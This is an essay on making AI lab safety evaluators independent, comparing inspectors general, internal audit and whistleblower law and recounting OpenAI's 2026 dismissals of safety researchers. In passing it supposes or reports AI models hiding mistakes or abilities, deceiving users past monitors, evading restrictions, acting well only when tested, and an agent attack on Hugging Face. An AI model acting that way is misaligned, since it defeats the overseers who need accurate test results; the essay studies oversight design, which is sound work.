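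A fixed share is still a crude measure of need. Some dangerous abilities are cheap to test for, while a model that works alone for days may take a lot of computing power to test, even if it cost little to train. Managers may also treat the minimum as a maximum. The evaluators should therefore be able to ask the board for more, as inspectors general can tell Congress that the budget proposed for their office is too small. The board should see the amount the evaluators request before management changes it.

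Evaluators can also waste resources and may ask for more time than a low-risk update needs. The lab could release reserved chips early once the evaluators confirm in writing that they have finished the planned tests. If the deployer thinks the evaluators are stalling, it could ask the board to shorten the period, but it would have to name the tests it wants to drop.

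## Staff careers, pay and protection from retaliation

A deployer can capture an evaluation team through its staff even if the team has a secure head and enough money. Individual testers decide which logs to read closely and which odd results to pass on, so the head usually sees only what they select. Suppose a tester finds that a model sometimes hides its mistakes, and a research manager sits on the panel that decides the tester's promotion or runs the product team the tester hopes to join. It is then easier for the tester to call the result inconclusive, and if they do, the head never learns about the finding.

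Frequent reorganizations add to the pressure on testers, because those who expect their team to close need to stay on good terms with the managers who might take them next. The Next Web lists three OpenAI safety teams that closed between May 2024 and February 2026, one of them after 16 months.

### Internal audit as a training ground

Many companies use internal audit to train future managers. Some recruit auditors intending to promote them into management, and others send existing employees through the audit department before promoting them. Either way, the auditors check the work of people who may soon be their colleagues or bosses.

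Companies that used internal audit as a training ground for managers paid higher external audit fees, according to *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function as a Management Training Ground on the External Auditor's Reliance Decision* (Messier, Reynolds and colleagues, 2011). External auditors can save effort by relying on internal auditors' work, but only if they trust it. In an experiment designed to explain the higher fees, external auditors rated internal auditors on a management track as less objective than others but no less competent.

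The experiment measured independence in appearance. It didn't test whether auditors who hope for a management job really go easier on managers.

In *Rotational internal audit programs and financial reporting quality*, Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015) combined interviews with a statistical comparison of companies. They found lower-quality financial reporting at companies that rotated staff through internal audit. The difference was smaller where other controls compensated, such as effective oversight by the board's audit committee.

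Companies that choose rotation may differ from the rest in other ways, so the study can't prove that rotation caused the difference. Even if it did, the reason may be inexperience rather than bias, because auditors who stay for two years may miss more than those who stay for ten. A lab would need to know which explanation is right, because longer postings would help with inexperience but would do little to reduce bias in a tester who still hopes to join the product team afterward.

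### The case for moving between teams

Evaluators who never leave evaluation can fall behind because training methods change within months. Someone who has recently built a model knows where its faults are likely to be. It also helps when evaluators move to product teams, because they know which records the remaining evaluators will need.

The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives an argument for OpenAI's decision to move its work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems. Warnings sent to a central risk team may be filed and forgotten, and the people who write the assessments may work far from the models. Many security organizations have made the same change. But engineers can sit next to evaluators without deciding their promotions, so a lab can get much of the benefit of the move without giving the deployer control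 over evaluators' careers.

A separate career ladder is the main way to keep evaluators' careers from depending on the deployer. Senior evaluators, perhaps with an outside expert, would decide promotions, and the top grades would pay as much as the equivalent grades in research. The deployer could comment on whether an evaluator's reports were clear and accurate, but would have no vote. A team of ten has room for only one or two managers, though, so the ladder needs senior technical grades for people who manage nobody. Otherwise ambitious evaluators will still look to the product teams for their next job.

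Cooling-off periods address staff moves between evaluators and the groups they evaluate. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, auditors are presumed to lack objectivity when they assess an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. When a member of an accounting firm's audit team becomes a top executive or finance chief at a listed company, US law since 2002 has barred the firm from auditing that company for a year. Because the firm loses the audit work, it has a reason to watch where its staff go.

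A lab may release several models during a twelve-month cooling-off period, so a rule based on models would fit better. Researchers who helped train a base model could not certify any product built on it, and testers who assessed a team's model could not join that team until its next major release. If the rule is too strict, testers who want to build models will leave for a rival, and California law voids most contracts that would prevent this.

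### Shares and bonuses

A launch bonus gives evaluators a reason to approve the launch, so a lab can exclude them from it. The lab could instead pay them for accuracy, measured by comparing each evaluator's findings with a back-check, as the Gujarat experiment did. Paying for the number of faults found would encourage false alarms.

Company shares are harder to deal with because they make up much of the pay at many AI companies. Suppose cancelling a launch would cut the share price by 3%. In the collusion model, an evaluator's loss on shares reduces the reward for reporting. The table continues the earlier worked example, in which it took a 20% risk of detection to deter an evaluator without shares from hiding a result. All figures are illustrative.

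| Evaluator's shares | Loss if the launch is cancelled | Lowest detection rate that deters silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20% |
| $2 million | $60,000 | 23% |
| $5 million | $150,000 | 27.5% |
| $10 million | $300,000 | 35% |

The largest holding has the same effect as threatening the evaluator with $300,000 in lost prospects, although nobody has made a threat. Shares can also bias people who would never knowingly hide a result.

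Owning shares can give an evaluator a reason to prevent a disaster that would damage the company's future, but the strength of that reason depends on the odds of a disaster and on when the evaluator can sell. If releasing a flawed model carries a 10% chance of a scandal that cuts the share price by 20%, the expected loss is 2%, less than the 3% loss from cancelling the release. At a 20% chance, the expected loss is 4%, so a shareholder does better if the release is cancelled. But an evaluator who can sell soon after the launch may avoid the later loss. Axios described OpenAI in August as preparing to go public, which would make it much easier for staff to sell their shares. The share price also doesn't reflect most of the harm that a dangerous model might do to people outside the company.

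When Anthropic commissions an external review of a Risk Report, the reviewing organization may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither may the reviewers or anyone above them in that organization. Anthropic's scaling policy sets no similar limit for the employees who draft the report or decide whether it is adequate.

Evaluators employed by a lab can't be free of all financial interest in it, since it pays their salaries. But the lab could pay them the value of their share grants in cash or in a broad investment fund, and offer to buy the shares they already own. This would be expensive for a young company that pays in shares because it is short of cash. A cheaper rule would cap evaluators' holdings and make them keep their shares for several years after any launch they assessed. Managers who can overrule the evaluators need similar limits, or the same bias will enter through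 their decisions.

### Exit agreements at OpenAI

A company can also silence employees by threatening to take back shares they have already earned. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing their vested shares. The agreements also forbade signers to mention that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to give up shares worth most of his family's wealth. He later told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI.

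Sam Altman apologized and said he hadn't known about the threat to vested shares. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released most former employees from the agreements. But a threat can keep people quiet even if no one carries it out, and outsiders couldn't count how many people this one had silenced.

In its scaling policy, Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticism of the company, in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. Anyone offered an agreement with such a clause may disclose that the clause exists.

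### Protection for people who raise concerns

Anthropic has a separate policy on retaliation and on reporting breaches of its scaling policy, and it still listed that policy as current on December 2, 2026. The company promises to protect people who report, to investigate promptly, and to promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. According to AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, and research partners and evaluation organizations can apparently use it too.

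AIWI also notes that this is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct and breaches of law under policies that it had not published when AIWI wrote. Because the policy focuses on breaches, a tester who thinks a risk assessment is far too optimistic may have no broken rule to report. Anonymity also offers little protection in a small team. If only three people have seen a test log, a complaint that describes the log nearly identifies its writer.

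California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, gives some of these protections legal force. Its whistleblower provisions apply to employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which includes most evaluators. A frontier developer may not punish or silence these employees for reporting what they reasonably believe is a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

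Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform their officers and directors at least quarterly. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This demanding standard helps employees because the company holds most of the records.

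The act protects employees who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't list outside safety organizations. It also doesn't clearly cover contractors, or smaller faults such as a model that often deceives its users without putting lives at risk.

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

The question of whom safety staff may talk to became public on October 1, 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three of them. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed breaches of its procedures and found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways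 with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

Two of the three fired employees had helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. One, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR, an independent nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. The other, Mikita Balesni, also worked on alignment evaluations. The third employee, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

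OpenAI told Forlini that the three had committed several violations, but did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a statement reported in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. It also denied that the firings were about "safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

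OpenAI had some reason to worry about secrets. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company suspected a leak of model designs, and that police had earlier arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. According to a letter by 20 House Democrats, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research.

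The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which it was his job to do, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations. Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their joint letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three researchers write that Wang had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. They say she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

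The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, and the best record of what the researchers shared may have been in messages that were automatically deleted. A lab has to be able to dismiss people who leak model designs, whatever team they work on. The three researchers also don't claim that OpenAI fired them for failing a model in testing or opposing a particular launch, so the case is not direct evidence that the company punishes staff for unwelcome test results.

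Korbak and colleagues' account suggests that OpenAI's rules left safety staff exposed. They say the company was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way, and that it never asked them about a rumored leak of a board-level memo. If so, people whose jobs required close contact with outsiders couldn't be sure what was allowed, and had no chance to answer one of the accusations circulating about them.

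Even if the dismissals were justified, colleagues may conclude that raising concerns is risky. Wang wrote that remaining staff were being told that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next". Before she posted this, an OpenAI research leader had told staff in a memo that the company does not fire people for raising concerns and "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, NPR reports. Yet staff had seen similar dismissals in 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a document on safety measures that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment.

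Reporting a problem inside the company may not feel like a good alternative. The lawmakers' letter, citing the New York Times, says two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

The three researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Such rules could list what staff may share, name the person who approves exceptions, and require a channel that keeps a record. The record would protect honest employees as well as the company. If an evaluator is accused of a breach, OpenAI could immediately suspend their access to sensitive files. It could dismiss them only after giving written reasons and having a director with no role in the launch hear both sides.

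The House Democrats want a broader promise from Altman not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin reports that they asked for answers to 11 sets of questions by November 13, including exactly what the three had shared and with whom. The promise would need to define safety information, because the design of a hard-to-monitor model is both relevant to safety and valuable to a thief.

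## Reporting lines and the right to publish

OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed disagree about what staff may tell outsiders. An evaluator that can officially report unfavorable findings without going through its managers is less likely to have to choose between staying silent and leaking them. US inspectors general can report this way to Congress and the public, and internal auditors can report this way to the board.

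### How an inspector general's findings leave the agency

An inspector general works under the agency head's "general supervision". The US law, published on govinfo, lets the head of a large agency delegate this supervision only to the officer next in rank, and no one else in the agency may supervise the inspector general. At smaller agencies, GAO notes, the head can't delegate it at all. These rules keep the managers of an audited program from supervising the auditor.

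An inspector general's office has three days to post an ordinary audit report on its own website after sending the final version to the agency head, according to the Congressional Research Service. The same deadline applies to any document that recommends corrective action. Since 2016, inspectors general have also had to send such documents to the relevant committees of Congress and to any member who asks.

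The twice-yearly report to Congress is slower because it passes through the agency head. The inspector general must deliver it to the agency head by April 30 or October 31. The agency head then has 30 days to send it to Congress and 60 more days to publish it. The agency head can dispute a finding by commenting on the report but cannot change it, so readers can still see the original.

An agency head who can't edit a report may still be able to delay its release. The Partnership for Public Service found that cabinet departments' reports on the six months to September 2025 took an average of 106 days to become public, twice as long as in 2020 to 2024. The government shutdown probably caused part of the delay, and the next round took the usual time on average. But the Homeland Security report took nine months, about five months longer than the law allows, which that department's inspector general's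 office blamed on shutdowns. Outsiders generally can't tell whether an inspector general finished late or the agency held the report back. Publishing the date the agency head received the report would show which happened.

### The seven-day letter

The law provides a faster route for urgent problems. An inspector general who finds "particularly serious or flagrant" problems must report them to the agency head immediately. The head has seven days to pass the report to Congress, and may again add comments but not change it. This duty covers 68 of the 70 inspectors general.

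Inspectors general hardly ever use the seven-day letter. Federal News Network's *Issa seeks closer relationship between IGs, Congress* (2012) reports GAO's finding that only one inspector general sent one in the three years from fiscal 2008, and none did between 1990 and the middle of 1998. The Transportation Department's inspector general also had none to report when a House committee asked about the period since January 2009, according to DOT OIG's *Letter to Chairman Issa Regarding Use of the Seven-Day Letter* (2012).

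Darrell Issa, the Republican who chaired that committee, thought inspectors general kept the letter as a last resort, to push agency leaders into acting. Issa objected to this because, if the threat works, nobody sends the letter and Congress never hears about the problem. He had just learned of an $800,000 conference in Las Vegas held by the General Services Administration, which manages federal property. Its inspector general had investigated for almost a year before the press found out, and Congress had heard nothing. Inspectors general also have a broader duty to keep Congress informed, which lets them raise a problem without calling it flagrant.

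The low count could mean that agency heads give way when threatened with a letter, that inspectors general use quieter channels, or that they are reluctant to embarrass the person who supervises them. A lab that adopted a similar letter therefore couldn't treat a year without one as proof that nothing had gone wrong.

In 2019 Charles Sheehan, the acting inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), had two disputes with Ryan Jackson, the administrator's chief of staff. Jackson refused to sit for an interview in one investigation and, in a separate audit, to tell auditors who had given him an advance copy of a scientist's testimony to Congress. After Sheehan's office took the matter to senior officials, Jackson replied by email that he would not "point fingers" and added "Welcome to Washington", according to the inspector general's office (EPA OIG, 2019).

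Sheehan sent EPA OIG's *"Seven Day Letter" to Administrator Wheeler* (2019) on October 29. Wheeler forwarded it to the congressional committees a week later. In December, the House Oversight Committee (2019) told him that the committees had first learned of the problem from the letter.

*Clash with IG over chief of staff cools down* (Bogardus, 2020) reports that Jackson gave the interview on December 18 but never answered the auditors' question. The agency also stood by legal advice that an inspector general cannot compel staff to give interviews. The letter therefore secured the interview in 50 days but did not change the agency's view of its obligations. A lab can prepare a new release in that time, so an urgent letter from its evaluator would achieve little unless the launch waited for the board's answer.

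### When an agency head may hold a report back

Some agency heads can stop an inspector general's work. GAO's *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (2009) lists seven bodies where the law allowed this: the Defense, Treasury, Homeland Security and Justice departments, the Postal Service, the Federal Reserve Board and the CIA. The permitted reasons include protecting national security, undercover operations and confidential sources. An agency head who uses this power must explain the decision to Congress.

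By 2009, the inspectors general's offices knew of only one case in which an agency head had used the power to block an inspector general's work. On January 23, 1998, the attorney general postponed a report on how the Justice Department had handled allegations linking the CIA and Nicaraguan rebels to crack cocaine. She said that publishing it would reveal sensitive information about an ongoing drug investigation. The inspector general informed Congress the same day. After the drug investigation ended, the attorney general withdrew her objection on July 14, and the inspector general published the report unchanged eight days later.

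This was a good way to keep a report secret because the official who wanted the delay had to sign for it, Congress knew that the report existed, and the delay ended when the reason for it did. But an agency can avoid these steps by obstructing its inspector general informally. In a March 2026 dispute over access to records, the Homeland Security inspector general's office (DHS OIG) pointed out that the secretary had never invoked her legal power to limit the office.

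### Two reporting lines for internal auditors

Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), a company's head of internal audit has a functional reporting line to the board for the substance of the work, and usually an administrative line to senior management for the day-to-day running of the office.

| | Functional line: the board | Administrative line: senior management |
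|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Approves the charter that sets out the auditors' powers | Offers views on the charter and supports it inside the company |
| Head of internal audit | Authorizes appointment and removal, and has a say in performance reviews and pay | Handles routine personnel matters |
| Work and money | Approves the audit plan and budget | Processes expenses and supplies offices and equipment |
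| Findings | Hears from the head directly, including without managers in the room | Responds to findings and carries out the repairs |

If the head of internal audit believes that management has accepted more risk than the company can tolerate, they must first raise this with senior management. If the two sides can't settle it, the head of internal audit must take the matter to the board, but doesn't have to persuade management or fix the problem.

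A direct reporting line to the board matters because each manager in between can weaken a warning. If a tester's warnings had to pass through four managers, and each passed on 90% of them at full strength, only about 66% would reach the board intact.

Management can still influence auditors through the administrative line. An executive who approves travel, equipment and system accounts can hinder an auditor's work without changing the audit plan. The standards also bind auditors rather than boards, so auditors can have strong formal rights but report to a weak board that doesn't read their reports.

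### Internal audit in a lab

Schuett argues for internal audit at frontier developers partly because boards depend on executives for information. Outside directors work part-time, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer can report how large the risks are, and a head of internal audit can tell the board how far to trust those reports. Schuett cites Sam Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, when OpenAI's directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information. Schuett concedes that nobody can say whether internal audit would have changed the outcome.

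The auditors would also look for reasons a lab's safety tests might mislead. The lab may never have tested for a particular ability, so the auditors would examine how it chooses its tests and ask which tests other developers run. The people who train a model often test it during training and want to release it, so an auditor could sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations. To learn how well the tests predict anything beyond themselves, the auditors could try to forecast later results from earlier ones. Skilled auditors might even test whether the model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested.

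The auditors would also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Schuett argues that pausing a release is so expensive that staff have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate, and they may treat the framework as a set of boxes to tick. Employees who don't trust their managers could bring complaints to the auditors. Because the auditors work for the company, an employee could show them a sensitive document without sending it outside.

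Schuett concedes that internal audit could delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks an audit of its methods could have added weeks or months. Labs now release models much faster, so an audit that began only when a model was finished would often end too late to inform the release decision. Because managers can capture internal auditors, Schuett wants outside reviewers as well. Few people know both auditing and AI, so he suggests hiring auditors and AI specialists and training each group in the other's field.

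His evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries, where studies associate it with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. That association may arise because well-run companies are more likely to have good internal auditors. Still, the proposal addresses a gap, since no other group in a typical lab has the job of telling the board when the safety team's methods are poor.

A lab that accepts the argument has to decide how to design the function. In a December 2025 paper, Gomez and colleagues set out choices about the function's scope, sourcing and frequency, each of which involves a trade-off.

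The scope of an audit determines how much the auditors can find. Auditors who check only whether staff followed the policy need little technical skill, but they would approve a useless test that someone ran on schedule. Anthropic's yearly outside review has this limit. Auditors who also judge the quality of the tests need much more expertise and must avoid designing tests they will later audit.

In-house evaluators know the systems and are available at short notice, while an outside firm has less to fear from the chief executive but wants its contract renewed. A small permanent team that reports to the board and hires specialists for difficult subjects, such as biological weapons, would combine some of the advantages. The board should sign the specialists' contracts, because management could otherwise choose a lenient firm, as plants in Gujarat did.

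An annual audit suits slow-moving matters such as how the company handles complaints, but release decisions need a quicker process. The auditors could review the test plan before training ends, then check a sample of the results as they arrive, so that little remains for the final week.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. In its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models commit to dividing responsibility for severe risks into four parts. A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages the risks. Managers are responsible for the risks that arise from their work. An executive such as a chief risk officer supports and monitors those managers. Someone such as a head of internal audit assures the board, or another suitable independent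 body, that the company's risk assessment and safeguards are adequate.

Under the code, the executive who monitors the risks cannot also run the core business that creates them, such as research or product development. OpenAI's new vice president, who is in charge of both safety and research, could not hold that post, though OpenAI may have given it to someone else. The code is looser on assurance. It accepts an "equivalent" to an internal audit function and calls for outside assurance only "as appropriate", so a company could formally comply while having a much weaker body than the one Schuett proposes.

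### What publication changed in Brazil

The best evidence on publishing an evaluator's findings comes from local government in Brazil. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending auditors to check how they had spent federal money. It put the results online and gave them to the media.

Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could run again in October 2004. Auditors reached some of them before the election and others afterward. Because a lottery set the order, Ferraz and Finan could compare mayors whose voters had the audit before the election with mayors who had equally bad records but whose voters did not.

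Publishing audit results before the election cut the chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points for mayors with two violations linked to corruption. The drop was larger where a local radio station could spread the news. In places with local radio, publication improved the chances of mayors whose audits found no corruption. When Ferraz and Finan grouped all the mayors together, regardless of what the audits had found, they saw little effect on average.

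In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) later compared municipalities that had been audited before with municipalities facing their first audit. They could do this because the lottery sometimes picked the same municipality twice. Corruption was 8% lower in the previously audited municipalities, and legal action against corruption was about 20% more likely there. Based on their model, they attribute most of the improvement to officials' fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution.

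The first study isolates the effect of publication, because voters in one group could read the audit and those in the other could not. The second measures the effect of the whole program. The government published all the audits, so nobody knows whether secret audits followed by prosecutions would have done as well.

A lab does not answer to voters, and its customers may care more about what a model can do than about how it scored on deception. Publication is likely to matter most when readers can act on it, such as a hospital that can postpone a purchase or an attorney general who can open an inquiry. A safety report that appears after customers have built products on a model comes too late to inform their decision to use it, like an audit published the day after an election.

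### Who may redact and who may delay

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives its evaluators a right to publish in their own name. Each company owns its safety documents, and its leaders decide what to remove. Anthropic at least discloses each redaction in its Risk Reports.

Labs have good reasons for some secrecy. Suppose a tester finds that a model can break into a common type of hospital software. The method would help criminals, so the lab should withhold it until the software's makers have fixed the flaw. Publishing exact test questions can also spoil a test, because later models may learn the answers in training. But the lab can safely report that the model succeeded, how often, and whether the safeguards stopped it. Wanting to hide those facts would suggest that the lab is protecting its sales.

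A deployer often has both a security reason and a reputational reason to withhold a finding. If its monitoring system misses half of a model's attempts to deceive users, publishing the details could help an attacker, and publishing the number would embarrass the deployer. The deployer can honestly cite security while acting to avoid embarrassment, and Moore and colleagues' work on bias suggests that it may not notice the difference. The deployer should therefore be able to propose redactions but not approve them.

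A security specialist outside the product and research divisions could decide what to redact from the evaluators' report, using a short written list of permitted reasons. The list would exclude harm to the company's reputation but could include trade secrets, such as the design of a model, provided the report still gave the finding that depended on them. For each redaction, the report would state the reason and the date of the next review. At least one director and one outsider with the right clearance would read the full text to check that the stated reasons were accurate.

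The 1998 case offers a good rule for delays. Whoever postpones a report signs a written reason, the board hears about it the same day, and the report comes out unchanged when the reason no longer applies. A six-month wait was tolerable for a historical inquiry, but a lab could release and retire a model in that time, so delaying a report should also delay the model's release unless the board votes to separate them. The main exception would be a report on a model already in use, when customers may need a repair more urgently than an explanation.

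Publishing evaluations also has drawbacks. Evaluators who know their every sentence will be public may write more cautiously, and lawyers may want to see each draft. A company that tests thoroughly and publishes its failures can look worse than one that barely tests. The evaluator's full report to the board should therefore be separate from the public version. The evaluator should sign the public version too, or state any omissions that would change a reader's conclusions.

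### Getting dissent to the board

The report to the board needs stronger protection than the public report, because the usual arguments for secrecy hardly apply to directors, who are legally responsible for the company. Anthropic's board usually sees employees' criticisms only after the executives have decided. OpenAI's board committee relies on the company's leaders for its reports, and they could leave out a dissent or reduce it to a line about "some concerns".

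A lab could borrow the rule for US inspectors general that lets the agency head comment on a report but not edit it. The evaluator would send its report to the board and the chief executive at the same time, and the chief executive could attach a reply. The seven days an agency head has to forward an urgent report to Congress would be too long when a launch is two days away. The simplest solution is to block the launch until the directors confirm that they have received both the report and the reply. The board could still approve the launch after reading the evaluator's objection, so the evaluator would not have a veto.

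The head of the evaluation team can also suppress dissent. If one tester in a team of ten thinks the model is hiding its abilities, the head may leave this out of the report to present a united front. Any tester who worked on the evaluation should be able to add a signed page that the head can answer but not remove. Signing takes some courage, so the lab would still need an anonymous channel.

A board that receives 40 objections before every launch will soon skim them. Schuett warns of "assurance fatigue", which sets in when a board receives many uncoordinated reports. A lab could limit the signed pages to objections that, if correct, would change the decision. The dissenting tester would make that judgment, and an internal auditor could later check whether testers were overusing the right or had stopped using it.

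## Access to models, records and people

Even an evaluator that reports directly to the board can report only what it has seen, and the deployer usually holds the records. US law gives inspectors general a right to all of their agency's records, but disputes at the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security show that an agency can narrow that right in practice.

### A right to "all" records

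The Justice Department's inspector general sometimes needed wiretap material, grand jury evidence or credit records from counterintelligence cases to judge the FBI's conduct. Separate laws keep each kind of record secret. The department asked its Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, whether those laws applied to the inspector general. The answer took 14 months, according to von Spakovsky and Seibler's *The Obama Administration's Defiance of Inspectors General*, a critique published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

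The Justice Department's July 2015 opinion, *Access of Department of Justice Inspector General to Certain Information*, concluded that officials could share the protected material for "many, but not all" of the inspector general's reviews. It found that neither the 1978 act's right to all records nor a condition Congress had put in the 2015 spending law overrode the secrecy laws. According to a passage quoted in emptywheel's *OLC Undermines DOJ Inspector General Independence*, officials could not share wiretap or grand jury material for a review that had little or no connection with the department's criminal law enforcement.

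The Intercept (2015) reported that the department's lawyers, rather than the inspector general's, would decide which reviews qualified. The department could therefore withhold evidence from an inquiry into its own waste or incompetence by ruling that the inquiry was too remote from law enforcement. Michael Horowitz, the inspector general, said that having to ask permission delayed reports (Fox Business, *Justice Department inspector general criticizes legal opinion on access to documents*). He later told senators that records for a review of the FBI's use of a bulk phone-records law had arrived the day before with parts blacked out (News Sniffer, *Justice Department Watchdog Fears Redaction Creep Will Obstruct Oversight*).

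Perkins and Uriarte (2015), testifying for the Justice Department, told the Senate that in April the deputy attorney general had ordered staff to hand over protected material promptly whenever the inspector general thought a review needed it. But she replaced that procedure after the opinion appeared. An evaluator can't rely on access that the audited body grants as a courtesy, because that body can change the terms.

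Congress tried again with a condition in the 2016 spending law. This time the Office of Legal Counsel accepted that the department "may (and must)" disregard the secrecy laws, but only until the end of the fiscal year (Justice Department's *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General* (2016)). The Inspector General Empowerment Act of December 2016 made the change permanent and applied it to every inspector general. An agency can now withhold a record only if an act of Congress expressly mentions the inspector general and limits their access to it. The main exception is that some agency heads can restrict sensitive work.

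The dispute lasted about two and a half years, from the request for a legal opinion to the new law. A lab would create the same gap by promising its evaluators access "subject to the company's confidentiality policies", because managers write and interpret those policies. A better rule would be that no company policy limits the evaluators' access unless the policy names the evaluators and the board has approved it.

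### The Homeland Security dispute of 2026

The 2016 law settled what inspectors general are entitled to see, but it did not guarantee them access. On March 2, 2026, Joseph Cuffari, the Homeland Security inspector general, wrote to Congress that his department had "systematically obstructed" his work, and he listed 11 cases. His staff had used a database of immigration enforcement records for about ten years before Immigration and Customs Enforcement ended their access in November 2025. The Transportation Security Administration sent extracts from its passenger-screening database but refused direct access, so the auditors couldn't check the extracts against the original.

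Cuffari thought the worst case concerned a criminal investigation with national security implications. His office asked for access to a counterintelligence database on April 3, 2025. In July the department promised access once the Director of National Intelligence approved, who did so on September 5. In late February 2026 the investigators still had no access. DHS OIG explained that the department wanted details of the investigation before granting access, and that the people who received them might be connected to the allegations.

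Kristi Noem, then the department's secretary, denied blocking anything. QOSHE's *Noem denies blocking investigations, as inspector general says he’s been ‘systematically obstructed’* (2026), a copy of a story in The Hill, reports that she told a House committee Cuffari could see anything if he provided a "scoping memo", which describes what a review will cover. But she said he wanted "unfettered access to every single thing in the department". Her department then told The Hill that it requires such a memo for classified databases, and that other intelligence agencies own much of the information in them. Mark Greenblatt, a former inspector general of the Interior Department, said that inspectors general give notice of audits, but that in five years he had never given his department a scoping memo for an investigation.

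Homeland Security has a reasonable argument about classified information, since a clearance doesn't entitle anyone to read everything. But that argument doesn't explain why Cuffari's staff lost access to an immigration database they had used for a decade. In two of the 11 cases, the outside agency that owned the intelligence had already approved access, and the department refused to give a briefing, the last formality. According to Cuffari's office, the department's lawyers cited no law that allowed them to refuse.

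Newhouse (2026) reports that in 2024 a committee made up mostly of inspectors general found that Cuffari had abused his authority, mainly in connection with an outside investigation of former employees who had questioned his qualifications. The finding makes him an imperfect witness, but it doesn't weaken his legal right to the records. It also shows that an evaluator with broad access can misuse its powers, so someone needs to check how it uses them.

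The dispute outlasted Noem's time in office. Markwayne Mullin, nominated to succeed her, promised to cooperate with the inspector general's investigation of one of her top aides, according to Zimmermann. That was much narrower than a promise to restore access to the databases.

### Why asking for each record weakens an evaluator

An evaluator that must request every record can ask only for records it knows exist. Each request also shows the deployer what the evaluator suspects. Even without forging a document or refusing a request outright, the deployer can then choose what to send, and every exchange takes time.

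Suppose a lab keeps 10,000 transcripts of employees working with a new model, and ten of them show the model evading a restriction. If the evaluator draws 3,000 transcripts at random, it has a 97% chance of getting at least one of the ten. If the lab chooses the 3,000, it can leave out all ten, and the evaluator will find nothing wrong in a sample larger than most audits use. The lab may not intend to mislead anyone, since a manager asked for "typical" transcripts will naturally leave out the strange ones.

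Delay can obstruct an evaluator as effectively as refusal. If each answer takes ten working days and raises a new question, five rounds take ten weeks. OpenAI replaced the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in less time than that, so an evaluator facing those delays would still have been waiting for records when the new model came out.

Evaluators who lack access also tend to reach no finding rather than an unfavorable one, which is a good outcome for a deployer that expects bad results. In September 2026, GAO finished an 18-month audit of how the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had handled data at federal agencies. Four agencies gave GAO incomplete information and two did not engage with it, so it could not tell whether the public's data had been protected, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026).

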